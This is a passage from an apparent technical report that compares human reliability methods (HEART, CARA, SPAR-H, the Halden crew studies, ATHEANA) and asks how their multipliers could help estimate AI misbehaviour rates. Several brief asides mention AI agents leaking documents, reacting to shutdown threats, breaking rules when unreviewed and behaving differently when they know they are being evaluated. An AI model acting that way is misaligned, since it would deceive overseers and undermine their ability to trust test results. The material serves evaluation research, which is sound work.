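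Gibson and Kirwan tried CARA on three *safety cases* (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), producing 27 error probabilities in all. The cases covered a landing guidance system, a display of aircraft positions at an aerodrome, and a procedure for low visibility. An earlier team had used HEART on the landing system, and CARA's figures were generally within a factor of ten of HEART's. Gibson and Kirwan call this a positive indication but not evidence that either method is accurate. It is weak support even for agreement, because the two methods share a formula and some multipliers. Applying CARA also drew attention to how much a dedicated alarm with sound and light could help the tower controllers. In CARA's table, controllers are 325 times as likely to miss a plain visual change as to miss a signal of that kind.

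### Breaking rules on purpose

Some conditions in HEART and CARA concern motives. HEART includes an incentive to use more dangerous procedures, which can multiply the error probability by up to 2, and CARA includes risk taking, which can multiply it by up to 4. But the formula treats a shortcut as a slip that has become more likely. Suppose a safety check takes 20 minutes, nobody verifies it, and half the staff skip it. At full strength, the incentive raises the error probability for task F only from 0.003 to 0.006, and reaching 50% would take a multiplier of 167. Habitual skipping has little to do with how often careful people slip, so it needs its own nominal probability.

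*The Human Contribution*'s chapter *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* treats the 1986 Chernobyl disaster as the case that made it necessary to distinguish errors from violations. One operator's slip let the reactor's power fall too low. Just before the explosions, the operators also deliberately broke major safety rules to get the plant into the right state for repeated tests of an electrical device, which was the task they had come to do.

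The standard methods cover such behaviour poorly, and THERP's procedure, like the engineering standard, excludes sabotage. Gibson and Kirwan say that CARA naturally focuses on general features of performance rather than on errors of commission. One nuclear method, INTENT, deals specifically with errors of intention. Bell and Holroyd thought it potentially useful but found little evidence that anyone used it.

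Leaving saboteurs out lets an analyst multiply the chance of a slip by the chance that an alarm is broken, because people do not time their slips to coincide with broken alarms. A saboteur would wait for the alarm to break, or break it. Multiplying the separate failure rates would then give far too low an estimate of how often the safeguards fail together.

Violations without malice are more promising to quantify, and Jeremy Williams tried to do so in *Assessing the likelihood of violation behaviour*, a 1996 report for the University of Manchester. The report brought together research on non-compliance from several unconnected fields, with 180 references. Williams proposed a list of *violation-producing conditions*, meant to play the same role for rule-breaking as error-producing conditions play for error, and tried to estimate basic probabilities of non-compliance to go with them.

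Williams found that people's compliance appears to depend on how likely they think they are to be caught and on how inconvenient the rule is. A group, or a person with status or authority, can shift behaviour systematically for better or worse. He reported strong evidence that a "model", someone whose example others can follow, has a predictable influence. He also noted that men and women differ systematically in how far they comply. Most of these conditions have counterparts that an AI tester could vary, for example by telling an agent that nobody will review its work or by letting it see another agent break the rule.

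Williams called the investigation "necessarily-brief" and concluded only that it "might well be possible, in due course" to quantify such influences. He hoped the investigation would lead to a formal technique for industry. Twenty years later, Bell and Williams revised HEART but left the multiplier for an incentive to use more dangerous procedures at 2. Neither of the two conditions they added concerned deliberate rule-breaking.

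## SPAR-H and its eight multipliers

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory developed the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Human Reliability Analysis method (SPAR-H) for the NRC. It divides tasks into two types, working out what to do and doing it, whereas HEART has nine. The analyst rates eight performance shaping factors on a worksheet, looks up the multiplier for each rating, and multiplies the base error rate by all eight. An AI developer who wanted one short list of factors for every test scenario would probably end up with something similar.

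### Why the regulator wanted a quick method

NRC analysts have to assess many events at many plants. Gertman, Blackman and colleagues (2005) write in *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* that the staff use the method to work out how much an inspection finding matters for a plant's risk, and to screen operating experience for precursors, which are events or conditions that could have led to a severe accident. Suppose an inspector finds that the procedure for starting a backup pump has been missing a page for six months. An analyst cannot spend weeks estimating how much more likely a crew was to fail during that time.

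THERP was too slow for this. According to Boring and Blackman, analysts needed considerable training to use it, and its simplified version, ASEP, served mainly for rough screening. They also found that matching real tasks to those in a table was inflexible and prone to mismatches. The Idaho team divided tasks only into very broad types and described the conditions in more detail.

The team started from a model of how an operator perceives, decides and acts, and listed the factors that psychologists knew to affect each step. Specialists in plant operations then cut the list to the six they considered most important, and the 1995 version used those six. In 1999 the team split one broad factor, covering complexity, stress and workload, into three, which brought the total to eight. The 2005 revision kept all eight. Other methods have proposed up to fifty factors, but the SPAR-H team aimed for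 reasonable coverage with as few as possible.

### One figure for thinking and one for doing

The nominal error probability is 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. Boring and Blackman trace the diagnosis probability to THERP's figure for a crew that has 30 minutes to diagnose an abnormal event. Thirty minutes is also an industry rule of thumb for how long operators should have before they must act. The action probability is the Reactor Safety Study's figure for activating a switch in error, and several THERP entries for simple actions have the same value.

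Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011) explain in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* that diagnosis, despite its name, covers all cognitive processing, from interpreting a confusing accident to deciding to act. Action covers only carrying out the decision, such as pressing a button or turning a dial. Since people rarely act without deciding to, Whaley and colleagues tell analysts to include both parts by default and to justify leaving either out. The analyst adds the error probabilities for the two parts, so a task under ordinary conditions has an error probability of 0.01 for diagnosis plus 0.001 for action, or 0.011.

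This is lower than the nominal value of 0.03 that THERP and ASEP suggest, according to Boring and Blackman. Boring and Blackman attribute the difference to SPAR-H's separation of thinking from doing, but SPAR-H's values for the two add up to only about a third of 0.03.

Most of the AI behaviour that worries developers would count as diagnosis, because the model goes wrong in deciding what to do. SPAR-H gives every such decision the same base error rate and uses only the eight factors to account for differences between decisions. Järviniemi and colleagues more cautiously fitted separate baselines to their AI data.

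### The eight factors

These are the multipliers in the 2005 version. The nominal level of every factor has a multiplier of 1.

| Factor | Worse than nominal | Better than nominal |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | Inadequate: certain failure; barely adequate: 10 | Extra: 0.1; expansive: 0.01 |
| Stress | Extreme: 5; high: 2 | None |
| Complexity | High: 5; moderate: 2 | Obvious diagnosis: 0.1 (diagnosis only) |
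| Experience and training | Low: 10 for diagnosis, 3 for action | High: 0.5 |
| Procedures | Not available: 50; incomplete: 20; poor: 5 | Symptom-oriented: 0.5 (diagnosis only) |
| Ergonomics (displays and controls) | Missing or misleading: 50; poor: 10 | Good: 0.5 |
| Fitness for duty | Unfit: certain failure; degraded: 5 | None |
| Work processes | Poor: 2 for diagnosis, 5 for action | Good: 0.8 for diagnosis, 0.5 for action |

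With symptom-oriented procedures, a crew can respond to the plant's readings without first identifying the cause. Work processes include the plant's culture and the role of its managers. For diagnosis while the plant is shut down or at low power, the analyst may choose any multiplier from 0.1 to 0.01 for expansive time.

Fixed levels spare the analyst from estimating what share of a condition's maximum effect is present, which HEART requires. The analyst still has to decide which part of the task a condition affects. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2012), in a conference paper with the same title as their guidance, tell analysts to rate the factors separately for diagnosis and action. The pump procedure with the missing page is rated "incomplete", which has a multiplier of 20. If the missing page affects only how operators carry out the steps, the estimate is 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03, about three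 times the ordinary figure. If it also affects how they decide what to do, the estimate is 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.22, twenty times the ordinary figure.

Analysts should depart from the nominal level only for a factor that is driving performance, and only if they have enough information to judge it. On the worksheet, "insufficient information" has the same multiplier as "nominal". This keeps analysts from guessing, but it also treats a factor nobody has looked into as harmless. A developer who did the same with an AI model would be assuming, for instance, that evaluation awareness has no effect because nobody has measured it.

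Whaley and colleagues define the levels for time by the margin between the time available and the time the task needs. Time is barely adequate with no margin, nominal with a small margin, extra with a larger one, and expansive when the margin exceeds the time needed. They concede that analysts cannot draw hard and fast lines between the last three levels, yet the multiplier falls from 1 to 0.01 across them.

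### Where the multipliers came from

The method's documentation never gave a clear account of its multipliers, so Boring and Blackman reconstructed one in 2007. Blackman had helped to write the 1995 version, so this is partly a developer's account of his own work. The team usually used expert judgement to choose an entry in THERP that seemed to represent a given level of a factor, then divided it by the nominal error probability. The table gives some of the results.

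| Level and multiplier | Source |
|---|---|
| Barely adequate time, 10 | THERP: 0.1 for diagnosis within 20 minutes, against 0.01 within 30 |
| Extreme stress, 5 | THERP's stress multiplier for skilled workers |
| High complexity, 5 | THERP: 0.005 for failing to respond correctly to six alarms at once, against 0.001 for three |
| Missing or misleading display, 50 | THERP: 0.05 for misusing a control that works the opposite way to what people expect |
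| Degraded fitness, 5 | Slightly above the value in HEART |
| Good work processes (diagnosis), 0.8 | CREAM, a method that Erik Hollnagel published in 1998 |

Some of these matches are loose. THERP's figures for diagnosis depend on the number of minutes since the event began, but SPAR-H's levels depend on how the time available compares with the time needed. Suppose a crew needs 15 minutes to diagnose a fault and has 45. The margin is twice the time needed, so the SPAR-H level is "expansive time" and the estimate for diagnosis is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. THERP's figure falls to 0.0001 only when the crew has a whole day. For 45 minutes it is between 0.01 and 0.001, at least ten times higher than SPAR-H's.

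A THERP figure can also give very different multipliers depending on which nominal error probability the team divides it by. THERP's table on written procedures has an entry of 0.05. In 1995 the team matched this entry to diagnosis with poor procedures and divided it by the nominal 0.01, which gives a multiplier of 5. In the current version, the team matched it to action with no procedures and divided it by the nominal 0.001, which gives 50. The team then applied the 50 to diagnosis too, which gives an error probability of 0.5, and this has no counterpart in the THERP entries Boring and Blackman list.

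THERP puts the chance of a wrong diagnosis under extreme stress at 0.25, whereas SPAR-H's multiplier of 5 gives 0.05. Boring and Blackman defend the lower figure by citing THERP's caveat that performance under extreme stress varies widely and that data are scarce, because experiments on it are difficult to run and raise ethical problems. This caveat is a good reason to distrust THERP's figure, but it isn't evidence for SPAR-H's.

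Where THERP gave no basis for a multiplier, the developers reasoned by analogy or chose a cautious value. In the 1995 version, an unfit operator had a multiplier of 25. The developers knew that unfitness contributed to accidents but had little evidence for setting levels, so they adopted what Boring and Blackman call a "conservative screening value". The 1999 revision replaced the multiplier with certain failure and added the level for degraded fitness. The developers gave poor crew dynamics a multiplier of 10 because they thought a crew that communicates badly would perform about as badly as one without training or procedures.

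That factor later became work processes. The team took the diagnosis multiplier of 2 for poor work processes from HEART's condition for an incentive to use more dangerous procedures, but SPAR-H applies it to poor management and culture in general. The multiplier for action is 5. Low experience also has different multipliers, 10 for diagnosis and 3 for action. Boring and Blackman attribute these differences to expert judgement about which effects the earlier figures had overstated or understated.

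The multipliers below 1 have the weakest basis. THERP had no formula for giving credit for good conditions, so the team inferred the values from expert judgement. Boring and Blackman say the values have no direct link to THERP or to empirical data, although their table ties the two time multipliers to THERP's figures for one hour and one day. The 0.5 for symptom-oriented procedures is extrapolated from the values for bad procedures. Boring and Blackman also describe the values as conservative, with a negligible effect on the result, which is fair for 0.5 or 0.8 but not for the 0.01 for expansive time. With every factor at its best level, the estimate for diagnosis falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million. Whaley and colleagues' procedure includes a minimum value so that an analyst can't report an arbitrarily small number.

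An AI developer would need multipliers both above and below 1. The developer can divide the misbehaviour rate measured in a test by the multiplier for an adverse condition to remove the effect of a provocation that is absent from ordinary use. The developer needs a multiplier below 1 to account for a safeguard that exists in ordinary use but not in the test, and the history of SPAR-H is little help in finding one.

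Gertman and colleagues say they could not benchmark SPAR-H against nuclear data, so they compare it with other human reliability analysis methods. Agreement with THERP would prove little, because so many of SPAR-H's numbers came from it.

### Keeping the estimate below 1

With multipliers as high as 50, the product can easily exceed 1. A diagnosis with barely adequate time (10), extreme stress (5) and high complexity (5) would have an error probability of 0.01 × 250 = 2.5. When three or more factors are adverse, Gertman and colleagues therefore have the analyst use a different formula. If *N* is the nominal error probability and *M* is the product of the multipliers, the human error probability (HEP) is

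HEP = *NM* / (*N*(*M* − 1) + 1).

For the example, this gives 2.5 / (0.01 × 249 + 1) = 2.5/3.49 = 0.72. The result is always below 1 because the denominator, *NM* + (1 − *N*), is always larger than the numerator, *NM*.

Gertman and colleagues present the formula as a correction, but it is exactly the formula for multiplying the odds, with *M* as the odds ratio. Multiplying the nominal odds, *N*/(1 − *N*), by *M* gives

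*MN* / (1 − *N*).

To turn odds into a probability, one divides them by one plus the odds:

[*MN*/(1 − *N*)] / [1 + *MN*/(1 − *N*)].

Multiplying top and bottom by (1 − *N*) gives

*MN* / (1 − *N* + *MN*) = *NM* / (*N*(*M* − 1) + 1),

which is the SPAR-H formula. The same calculation is easy to do by hand. Barely adequate time (10), high stress (2) and moderate complexity (2) multiply the nominal odds of 1 to 99 by 40, which makes them 40 to 99, a probability of 40/139 or 0.29.

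An analyst using SPAR-H multiplies the probability of error when one or two factors are adverse, and the odds of error when three or more are. These estimates for diagnosis show the strange effects of switching from probabilities to odds.

| Adverse multipliers | Product | SPAR-H estimate | Estimate if the analyst always multiplied odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 20, 2 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
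| 10, 2, 2 | 40 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 20, 5 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 20, 5, 2 | 200 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 10, 5, 5 | 250 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The multipliers for incomplete procedures and high stress (20 and 2) have the same product as those for the three milder conditions (10, 2 and 2), but the first estimate is 0.40 and the second is 0.29. The fourth and fifth rows show a worse problem, because adding a difficulty lowers the estimate. A crew with incomplete procedures and extreme stress has a failure probability of 1, which drops to 0.67 if the task also becomes moderately complex. Two factors can also still give an impossible probability. A diagnosis with no procedures under extreme stress comes to 2.5, because the rule does not call for the correction when there are only two factors.

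The choice between multiplying the probability and multiplying the odds matters much less for action tasks. With a nominal error probability of 0.001 and multipliers whose product is 40, multiplying the probability gives 0.040, while multiplying the odds gives a probability of 0.038.

Using odds throughout would remove the inconsistency but would also change the meaning of the larger multipliers, which the team calculated as ratios of probabilities. A multiplier of 50 for missing procedures raises the probability of a diagnosis error from 0.01 to 0.5, which is equivalent to an odds ratio of 99. Anyone who wants to multiply odds should therefore estimate odds ratios from the start, as Järviniemi and colleagues did for AI models. Since AI scenario rates are often high, a developer would have to routinely use the formula that SPAR-H reserves for exceptional cases.

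### When one cause counts three times

Neither formula detects overlap between the factors. Stress in a control room often comes from lack of time, a complex situation, poor procedures or poor training, which SPAR-H covers with other factors. Whaley and colleagues therefore warn repeatedly against double counting. If a crew's main problem is having only five minutes to act, the analyst should rate time, not complexity, as adverse. If the crew faces several malfunctions and misleading instruments at once, complexity is the main problem. The analyst should rate both as adverse only if each would make the task harder on its own. The analyst can also count both when they have opposite effects, as when a crew has plenty of time for a complex task.

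In the example with multipliers of 10, 2 and 2, the estimate for diagnosis is 0.1 if shortage of time is the only real problem. An analyst who also notes that the crew feels stressed and that the task seems harder in a hurry will get 0.29, nearly three times as high, from a single cause. Similarly, in an AI scenario, a threat to shut the model down might also give it a conflicting goal and a deadline, and a tester who listed these as three factors could count the threat three times.

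Even factors with separate causes may not combine as the formula requires. Boring and Blackman repeat a warning from SPAR-H's documentation that the data behind the multipliers "may not function in the multiplicative manner prescribed by the method", and that the factors do not necessarily act independently. THERP's table allows for interaction between stress and skill, but SPAR-H gives each its own multiplier, so in its formula stress multiplies a novice's error probability by the same number as an expert's. The correction prevents probabilities above 1, but it still assumes that stress multiplies the odds of error equally for both.

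Boring and Blackman accept that SPAR-H "does not guarantee valid HEP estimates", but still consider it useful for sorting and comparing the ways people add to a plant's risk. They refer analysts to the NRC's guide to good practice, which recommends checking each estimate against the plant's history, other analyses and what experts know about the task.

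## Tests of the predictions against real crews and recorded errors

The multipliers in THERP, HEART and SPAR-H rest largely on judgement, so analysts need to compare the methods' predictions with what people actually do. Predictions can be right about the *ranking* of tasks by difficulty, the *effect size* (how much a factor changes the chance of failure), or the *absolute rate* (the actual chance of failure).

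Suppose that crews fail a task with probability 0.01 when a display works and 0.1 when it misleads them. Three invented methods give these estimates:

| Method | Display works | Display misleads | Ranking | Effect size | Absolute rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.04 | Right | Too small (2, not 10) | Wrong |
| B | 0.001 | 0.01 | Right | Right | Ten times too low |
| C | 0.1 | 0.01 | Wrong | Wrong | Right only on average |

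A plant manager deciding which display to repair first needs only the ranking. An AI developer adjusting a scenario's misbehaviour rate to a specific context needs effect sizes, and the decision to release a model depends on the absolute rate.

### Errors that someone had counted

In a validation exercise published in 1996 and 1997, Barry Kirwan and colleagues had assessors use THERP, HEART or JHEDI (a method from the British nuclear industry) to estimate error probabilities for tasks whose error rates the researchers already knew. *Estimating the impact of label design*, a paper that applies HEART to medication errors, summarises the results. The estimates as a whole correlated significantly with the known values, and 23 individual correlations were significant. Precision ranged from 60% to 87% and averaged 72%. The highest figure for HEART was about 77%.

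The correlations are mainly evidence about ranking, since estimates that are all ten times too high can still correlate perfectly with the true values. Precision concerns absolute rates, but its strictness depends on the margin of error allowed. If that margin is a factor of ten, an estimate of 0.003 counts as precise for any true value from 0.0003 to 0.03. The tests also needed tasks where people err often enough to count the errors, so the results may not hold for very rare failures.

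A study for the NRC tested predictions of absolute rates on a larger sample, using the exams that operators take to keep their licences. Operators had failed 45 of 4,071 critical tasks, or 1.1%. Licence examiners from Pacific Northwest Laboratory applied ASEP, the simplified version of THERP, to a random sample of 162 of these tasks. The average of their estimates was off by a factor of two. That is close by the standards of this field, but method C in the table above would also do well on a comparison of averages. The examiners also used their long experience of such exams to fill gaps in the records, so some of the accuracy may come from that experience rather than from ASEP.

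### Fourteen crews at Halden

The Halden Reactor Project in Norway has a full simulator of a reactor control room. The NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) compares how 14 crews of licensed operators handled simulated accidents there with what 13 teams of analysts had predicted. Most teams used different methods, including HEART, SPAR-H and several methods derived from THERP.

The crews did not know which accidents to expect. The Halden staff analysed the crews' performance without seeing the predictions, and the people assessing the predictions finished reviewing the analysts' work before they saw the crews' results.

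The tests used two kinds of accident, each with an easy and a hard version. In one, a tube bursts in a steam generator, where hot water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. The crew has to work out which steam generator is leaking and isolate it. In the hard version, a steam pipe also breaks, and the radiation readings that would normally reveal the leak are missing. In the other accident, the steam generators lose their water supply, and the crew eventually has to cool the reactor by pumping water directly through it. The table shows some of the results.

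| Task | Crews that failed |
|---|---|
| Shut off a leaking relief valve within five minutes, when its indicator wrongly shows "closed" | 7 of 7 |
| Start direct cooling before the steam generators run dry, with two of three gauges stuck | 7 of 10 |
| Isolate the leaking steam generator, without radiation readings | 7 of 14 |
| Isolate the leaking steam generator, with radiation readings | 1 of 14 |
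| Start direct cooling before the steam generators run dry, with all gauges working | 0 of 10 |
| Shut off the leaking relief valve within five minutes, when its indicator correctly shows "open" | 0 of 7 |

As a group, the analysts ranked the tasks fairly well. For the burst tube, their estimates followed the order of difficulty across the four hardest tasks. They barely distinguished between the five easiest, but the crews' results did not fully separate those either. Individual teams did worse, and their estimates often did not follow the order of difficulty.

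Many teams underestimated the absolute error rates for the hardest tasks. One team, using ASEP, estimated a 0.025 probability that a crew would miss the relief valve, but all seven crews missed it. If the estimate were right, that would happen about six times in a trillion. The team had assumed that a crew following the right procedure must already have diagnosed the problem, so it counted only slips in carrying out the steps. Other teams correctly identified what would make a task hard but did not raise their estimates to match.

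For a single task in the burst-tube accident, the estimates typically differed by a factor of about 100, even after the organisers set aside the highest and the lowest. No method gave consistently high or low estimates. The NRC report therefore warns regulators, who often assume that a particular method gives cautious estimates and use it for screening.

### How much did the misleading indicator matter?

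The relief valve case comes closest in the study to an experiment on a single factor, because half the crews saw a misleading indicator and half saw a correct one. For a misleading display, SPAR-H multiplies the nominal diagnosis error probability of 0.01 by 50, which gives 0.5. All seven crews that saw the misleading indicator failed, which would have a probability of only 0.008 (0.5⁷) at that rate. The effect was therefore probably larger than SPAR-H's multiplier allows.

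Part of the reason may be that the misleading indicator interacted with the time limit. Clearer signs of the leak would have appeared after the five minutes were up, so the indicator would probably have done less harm to a crew with more time. The crews with the correct indicator had the same five minutes and all succeeded.

Some teams' estimates also varied too little. Their highest and lowest differed by less than a factor of ten, although the crews' failure rates ran from zero to 100%. An analyst who starts from ordinary conditions and uses multipliers that are too small will underestimate failure rates in hard conditions. An AI developer would instead start from a provocative scenario and divide its rate, so multipliers that are too small would make the estimate for ordinary use too high.

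### Stuck gauges and second chances

Under the procedure for a loss of water supply, crews start direct cooling when the level in two of the three steam generators falls below 12%. In the hard version, two gauges stuck slightly above 12% while the real level fell to zero, so a crew that followed this instruction literally would never have started direct cooling.

Three of the ten crews started in time, but only one had worked out that the gauges were wrong. The other two had unintentionally raised the pressure in the reactor, which happened to meet the procedure's other condition for starting. All three count as successes despite this difference. Similarly, a tester who only counts leaked documents would record good behaviour for an AI agent that tried to leak one but mistyped the address.

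The seven crews that missed the deadline all started direct cooling within the next 25 minutes, though the slowest took 24. Most of the analysts had expected more trouble, using THERP's dependence rules, or rules derived from them, under which a first failure makes a second more likely.

In THERP's formula for high dependence, the probability of failing again is always at least 0.5. If it were 0.5 for each crew, all seven would succeed less than 1% of the time, so the result is strong evidence against high dependence. For moderate dependence, the probability is always at least one in seven. At that rate, all seven would succeed 34% of the time, so the result does not rule out moderate dependence.

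The NRC report attributes the crews' recovery to changes in the situation. They had more time, the flat lines on the stuck gauges had become more obvious, and a competing task had gone away. Analysts usually judge dependence by features that stay fixed, such as whether the same crew is using the same procedure, and so can miss changes like these. A second copy of an AI model may likewise check the first one's work better if it sees new evidence.

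### Why a clean record proves little

The Halden results are much more useful for detecting estimates that are too low for hard tasks than for checking estimates for easy ones. The table shows how often all 14 crews would succeed at a task at different true probabilities of failure.

| True probability of failure | Chance that all 14 crews succeed |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 98.6% |
| 0.01 | 86.9% |
| 0.1 | 22.9% |
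| 0.5 | 0.006% |

Fourteen successes in 14 attempts are strong evidence against a failure probability of 0.5, but they are almost as likely at 0.01 as at 0.001. The study's 90% interval for zero failures in 14 runs from 0.0001 to 0.13, so two analysts' estimates could differ by a factor of 500 and both fall within it. For seven failures in ten, the top of the interval is only about twice the bottom. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure probability is below 0.001 would take about 3,000 crews with no failures.

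The organisers therefore gave more weight to a ranking of difficulty that also took near misses and visible struggles into account. For example, one crew in 14 failed to lower the reactor's pressure correctly and one in 14 failed to isolate the leak in the easy version, but the organisers ranked lowering the pressure as harder because more crews had trouble with it. The ranking makes better use of the evidence, but *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance*, a 2016 paper on the Halden study and its American successor, acknowledges that it is partly subjective. Testing predictions against it partly means comparing the judgements of two groups of experts.

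Even a precise failure rate from the simulator would not be the rate at a real plant. The designers had chosen unusually difficult combinations of faults and set stricter time limits than most risk assessments use. The crews were also one operator short. Several crews that failed by the study's criteria went on to complete the task and bring the accident under control. AI testers can run far more trials, but that does not remove the difference between test conditions and real use.

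### The same method in different hands

Nearly every Halden team used a different method, so the organisers could not cleanly separate the faults of a method from those of its users. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) addressed this by giving each of four methods to at least two teams. This time the analysts, in nine teams, could visit the plant, watch a crew in training and interview the trainers. Four crews then worked through three accidents in the plant's own simulator.

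All four crews failed the hardest task. They had to protect the seals of the reactor's main pumps after their cooling failed, while an unrelated electrical fault was setting off many other alarms. Three crews failed to isolate a tube that burst after a loss of water supply. None failed either of the other two tasks with results.

Liao, Forester and colleagues (2014), in *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study*, report that for most tasks, estimates from teams using the same method differed by about a factor of ten or less. The two SPAR-H teams agreed with each other less well than the teams using other methods. Most teams ranked the tasks correctly, though a few mixed up the two hardest. Many again underestimated the hardest one.

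The teams disagreed most about the easiest task, a burst tube with no complications. Every team rated it the least likely to go wrong, but the highest estimate for it was about 1,000 times the lowest. Liao and colleagues suggest that the field has no agreed baseline for good conditions. A scheme for AI would have the same weakness if developers agreed on which factors make misbehaviour more likely but not on how often it happens without them.

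Several choices that the methods leave to the analyst contributed to the spread:

- **Time.** Some methods read the chance of failure off a curve. On THERP's diagnosis curves, a crew with 30 minutes is only a tenth as likely to fail as a crew with 20, so analysts who disagree by ten minutes can disagree tenfold.
- **Recovery.** Some analysts gave crews credit for noticing and correcting their own errors. Others left this out, in some cases because they preferred a cautious estimate.
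- **Factors.** Definitions overlap, so analysts could assign the same difficulty to different factors or rate it at different levels. When a method had no suitable factor, some stretched an existing one to fit.
- **Interviews.** Analysts came away from their talks with the plant's trainers with different impressions.

One unusually low estimate came from a team that had misunderstood the definition of the task.

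Forester and colleagues also found that some teams with similar total estimates differed widely in how much of the risk they attributed to working out what to do and how much to doing it. The split matters because a plant would reduce the first risk with clearer instruments or better training in diagnosis, and the second with better controls. The teams agreed most closely on how crews would cope if the reactor shut down automatically before they shut it down themselves. Eight of the nine estimates were well within a factor of ten of each other, but every crew shut the reactor down by hand first, so nobody found out whether the estimates were right.

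The teams disagreed less than those in the Halden study, but this is weak evidence that the methods had improved. Some of the analysts had taken part in the Halden study, and most knew its results. They may also have understood American crews better, and the visit gave them more information. An AI developer who asks people to rate the factors in a scenario should have several of them do it independently and report how much their ratings differ, since one person's rating can't show this variation.

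### Training records and simulated crews

Operators train in simulators throughout their careers, so a database of training sessions can grow far larger than any one-off experiment. One such database, SACADA, records what crews did and under what conditions. With enough records, researchers can estimate effect sizes by comparing failures on similar tasks under different conditions.

*Expanding the Causal Logic Foundations of Human Reliability Analysis* (Levine, 2025) uses SACADA to model how crews gather information, make decisions and act. The models are Bayesian networks, diagrams of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. A network can hold a separate probability for each combination of causes, so it can represent interactions that a simple product of multipliers misses.

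The data still had gaps, so for one of the networks Levine took the probabilities for high and very high workload from SACADA but needed a multiplier from SPAR-H for ordinary workload. Levine then checked the models against operating experience at German nuclear plants and against the American study, although the American study had only four crews and so provides little evidence about low probabilities. Crews in training also know that an instructor is watching and may be more careful than on a quiet night shift, so the records have a problem much like evaluation awareness in AI.

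In *TEAM-SimHRA*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) replaced the crew with three copies of a language model, which played a supervisor, a coordinator and an operator in replays of the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. They wanted to reproduce failures of teamwork, such as juniors keeping quiet in front of a superior, which methods built around individual tasks leave out. The simulated crew at Three Mile Island took an average of 134.8 minutes to correct its mistaken view of the reactor, compared with 138 minutes in the real accident. The simulations passed 43.5% of the researchers' own checks of historical plausibility for Three Mile Island and 52.6% for Chernobyl.

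The close match on time is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers based the characters on the real operators and wrote tendencies such as deference to authority into their instructions. Another model checked each round and secretly corrected any character that departed from history, for example by recovering from the accident too soon. The simulation also covered only about 150 minutes, so the delay could not have been much longer than the real one. Both accidents are among the most thoroughly documented in the industry, and the models' training data probably included accounts of them. The Halden analysts, by contrast, had to make their predictions before they knew what the crews had done. Researchers could test language-model crews in a similar way by running them without corrections on new simulator scenarios and only then comparing their failures with those of human crews.

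## ATHEANA and IDHEAS, two departures from multiplying factors

THERP, HEART and SPAR-H all start from an error rate for good or ordinary conditions and multiply it by a number for each thing that is wrong. The NRC has developed two methods that depart from this approach. Analysts using A Technique for Human Event Analysis (ATHEANA) search for situations in which a crew would go wrong, and experts then estimate the chance of failure in each. Analysts using the Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS) still adjust a base rate, but they add the effects of most factors instead of multiplying them, and they take their numbers from a large collection of error data.

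### When the wrong action seems right

An *error-forcing context* is a combination of plant conditions and performance shaping factors in which a wrong action is likely to seem right to the crew. The accident at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979 is an example. The plant lost its normal supply of feedwater, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor and then failed to close. The light on the control panel showed only that the signal to close had been sent, but it made the valve appear shut.

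Coolant escaped through the valve for more than two hours. Meanwhile, steam forming in the cooling system pushed water up into the pressuriser, the tank whose level the operators used to judge how much water the system held. They had been trained not to let this tank fill completely, so they cut back the emergency pumps. That would have been sensible if the system had really been too full. According to an NRC account, the operators overlooked for a long time the possibility that the coolant was part steam, despite many symptoms, including temperature readings that pointed to core damage.

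An analyst using a method like SPAR-H can easily apply the multiplier for a misleading display. But before the accident, it would have been hard to think of the stuck valve, the light, the rising level and the training rule together, and a list of eight separate factors gives little help with that.

ATHEANA's developers claim that serious accidents typically arise from such combinations, not from ordinary slips that stress or haste has made more frequent. *Evaluation of Human Error Probabilities for Post-Initiating Events* (Dawson, 2007), a thesis comparing three methods, states that no serious accident in the nuclear records followed the sequence of events that analysts would have expected.

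The accident record is weak support for this claim. Serious accidents are few, and anyone who knows how one ended can find conditions that made the crew's mistakes look reasonable. Accident reports also leave out the crews who met similar conditions and coped. The Halden crews' failures with a misleading valve indicator are better evidence that context can be decisive, because the researchers chose the conditions in advance. But the experiment can't show what share of real accidents begins with misleading conditions.

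### Searching for the context

The NRC's *Technical Basis and Implementation Guidelines for A Technique for Human Event Analysis* (2000) is the main description of ATHEANA. As Dawson summarises it, the method needs a team that includes risk analysts, operators, trainers and specialists in heat and water flow. The team picks an initiating event, such as a broken pipe, and lists the functions the plant must perform to survive it. For each function, the team works out how operators could defeat it, either by doing something harmful or by failing to act.

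The team then describes the base case, which is how everyone expects the event to unfold, including the instrument readings, procedures and timing. Next it looks for habits and beliefs that could mislead a crew. At some plants, operators have an unwritten rule to "beat the automatic system when practical", which makes them more likely to act too early. Operators may also expect an accident to go the way it went in their last simulator session.

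With these weaknesses in mind, the team searches for credible departures from the base case in which a habit would lead to a mistake. It adds equipment faults and other complications until the context is complete. Finally, it considers whether new alarms or other people would alert the crew in time, and drops any context from which the crew would probably recover.

Dawson describes a small trial at one plant that tested two such contexts in a simulator. Both began with a leak that required continuous pumping to keep the core covered. In one context, one of the two pressure gauges was out for repair and the other had stuck at a plausible value, so the reactor seemed further from boiling than it was. The crew followed the procedure and stopped the pumps too soon. One operator had realised that the gauge might have failed but did not say so.

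In the other scenario, the alarm that should warn of an empty water tank was out of service. The team expected the crew to run the pumps dry, but the crew watched the tank's level throughout, and a supervisor realised that maintenance work could have disabled the alarm. The team's prediction was therefore right in one of the two scenarios. The plant's analysis had retained neither, because neither seemed significant enough.

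### Estimating failure within a context

For a given accident scenario, the full ATHEANA calculation is

failure probability = sum of P(context) × P(wrong action in that context) × P(no recovery),

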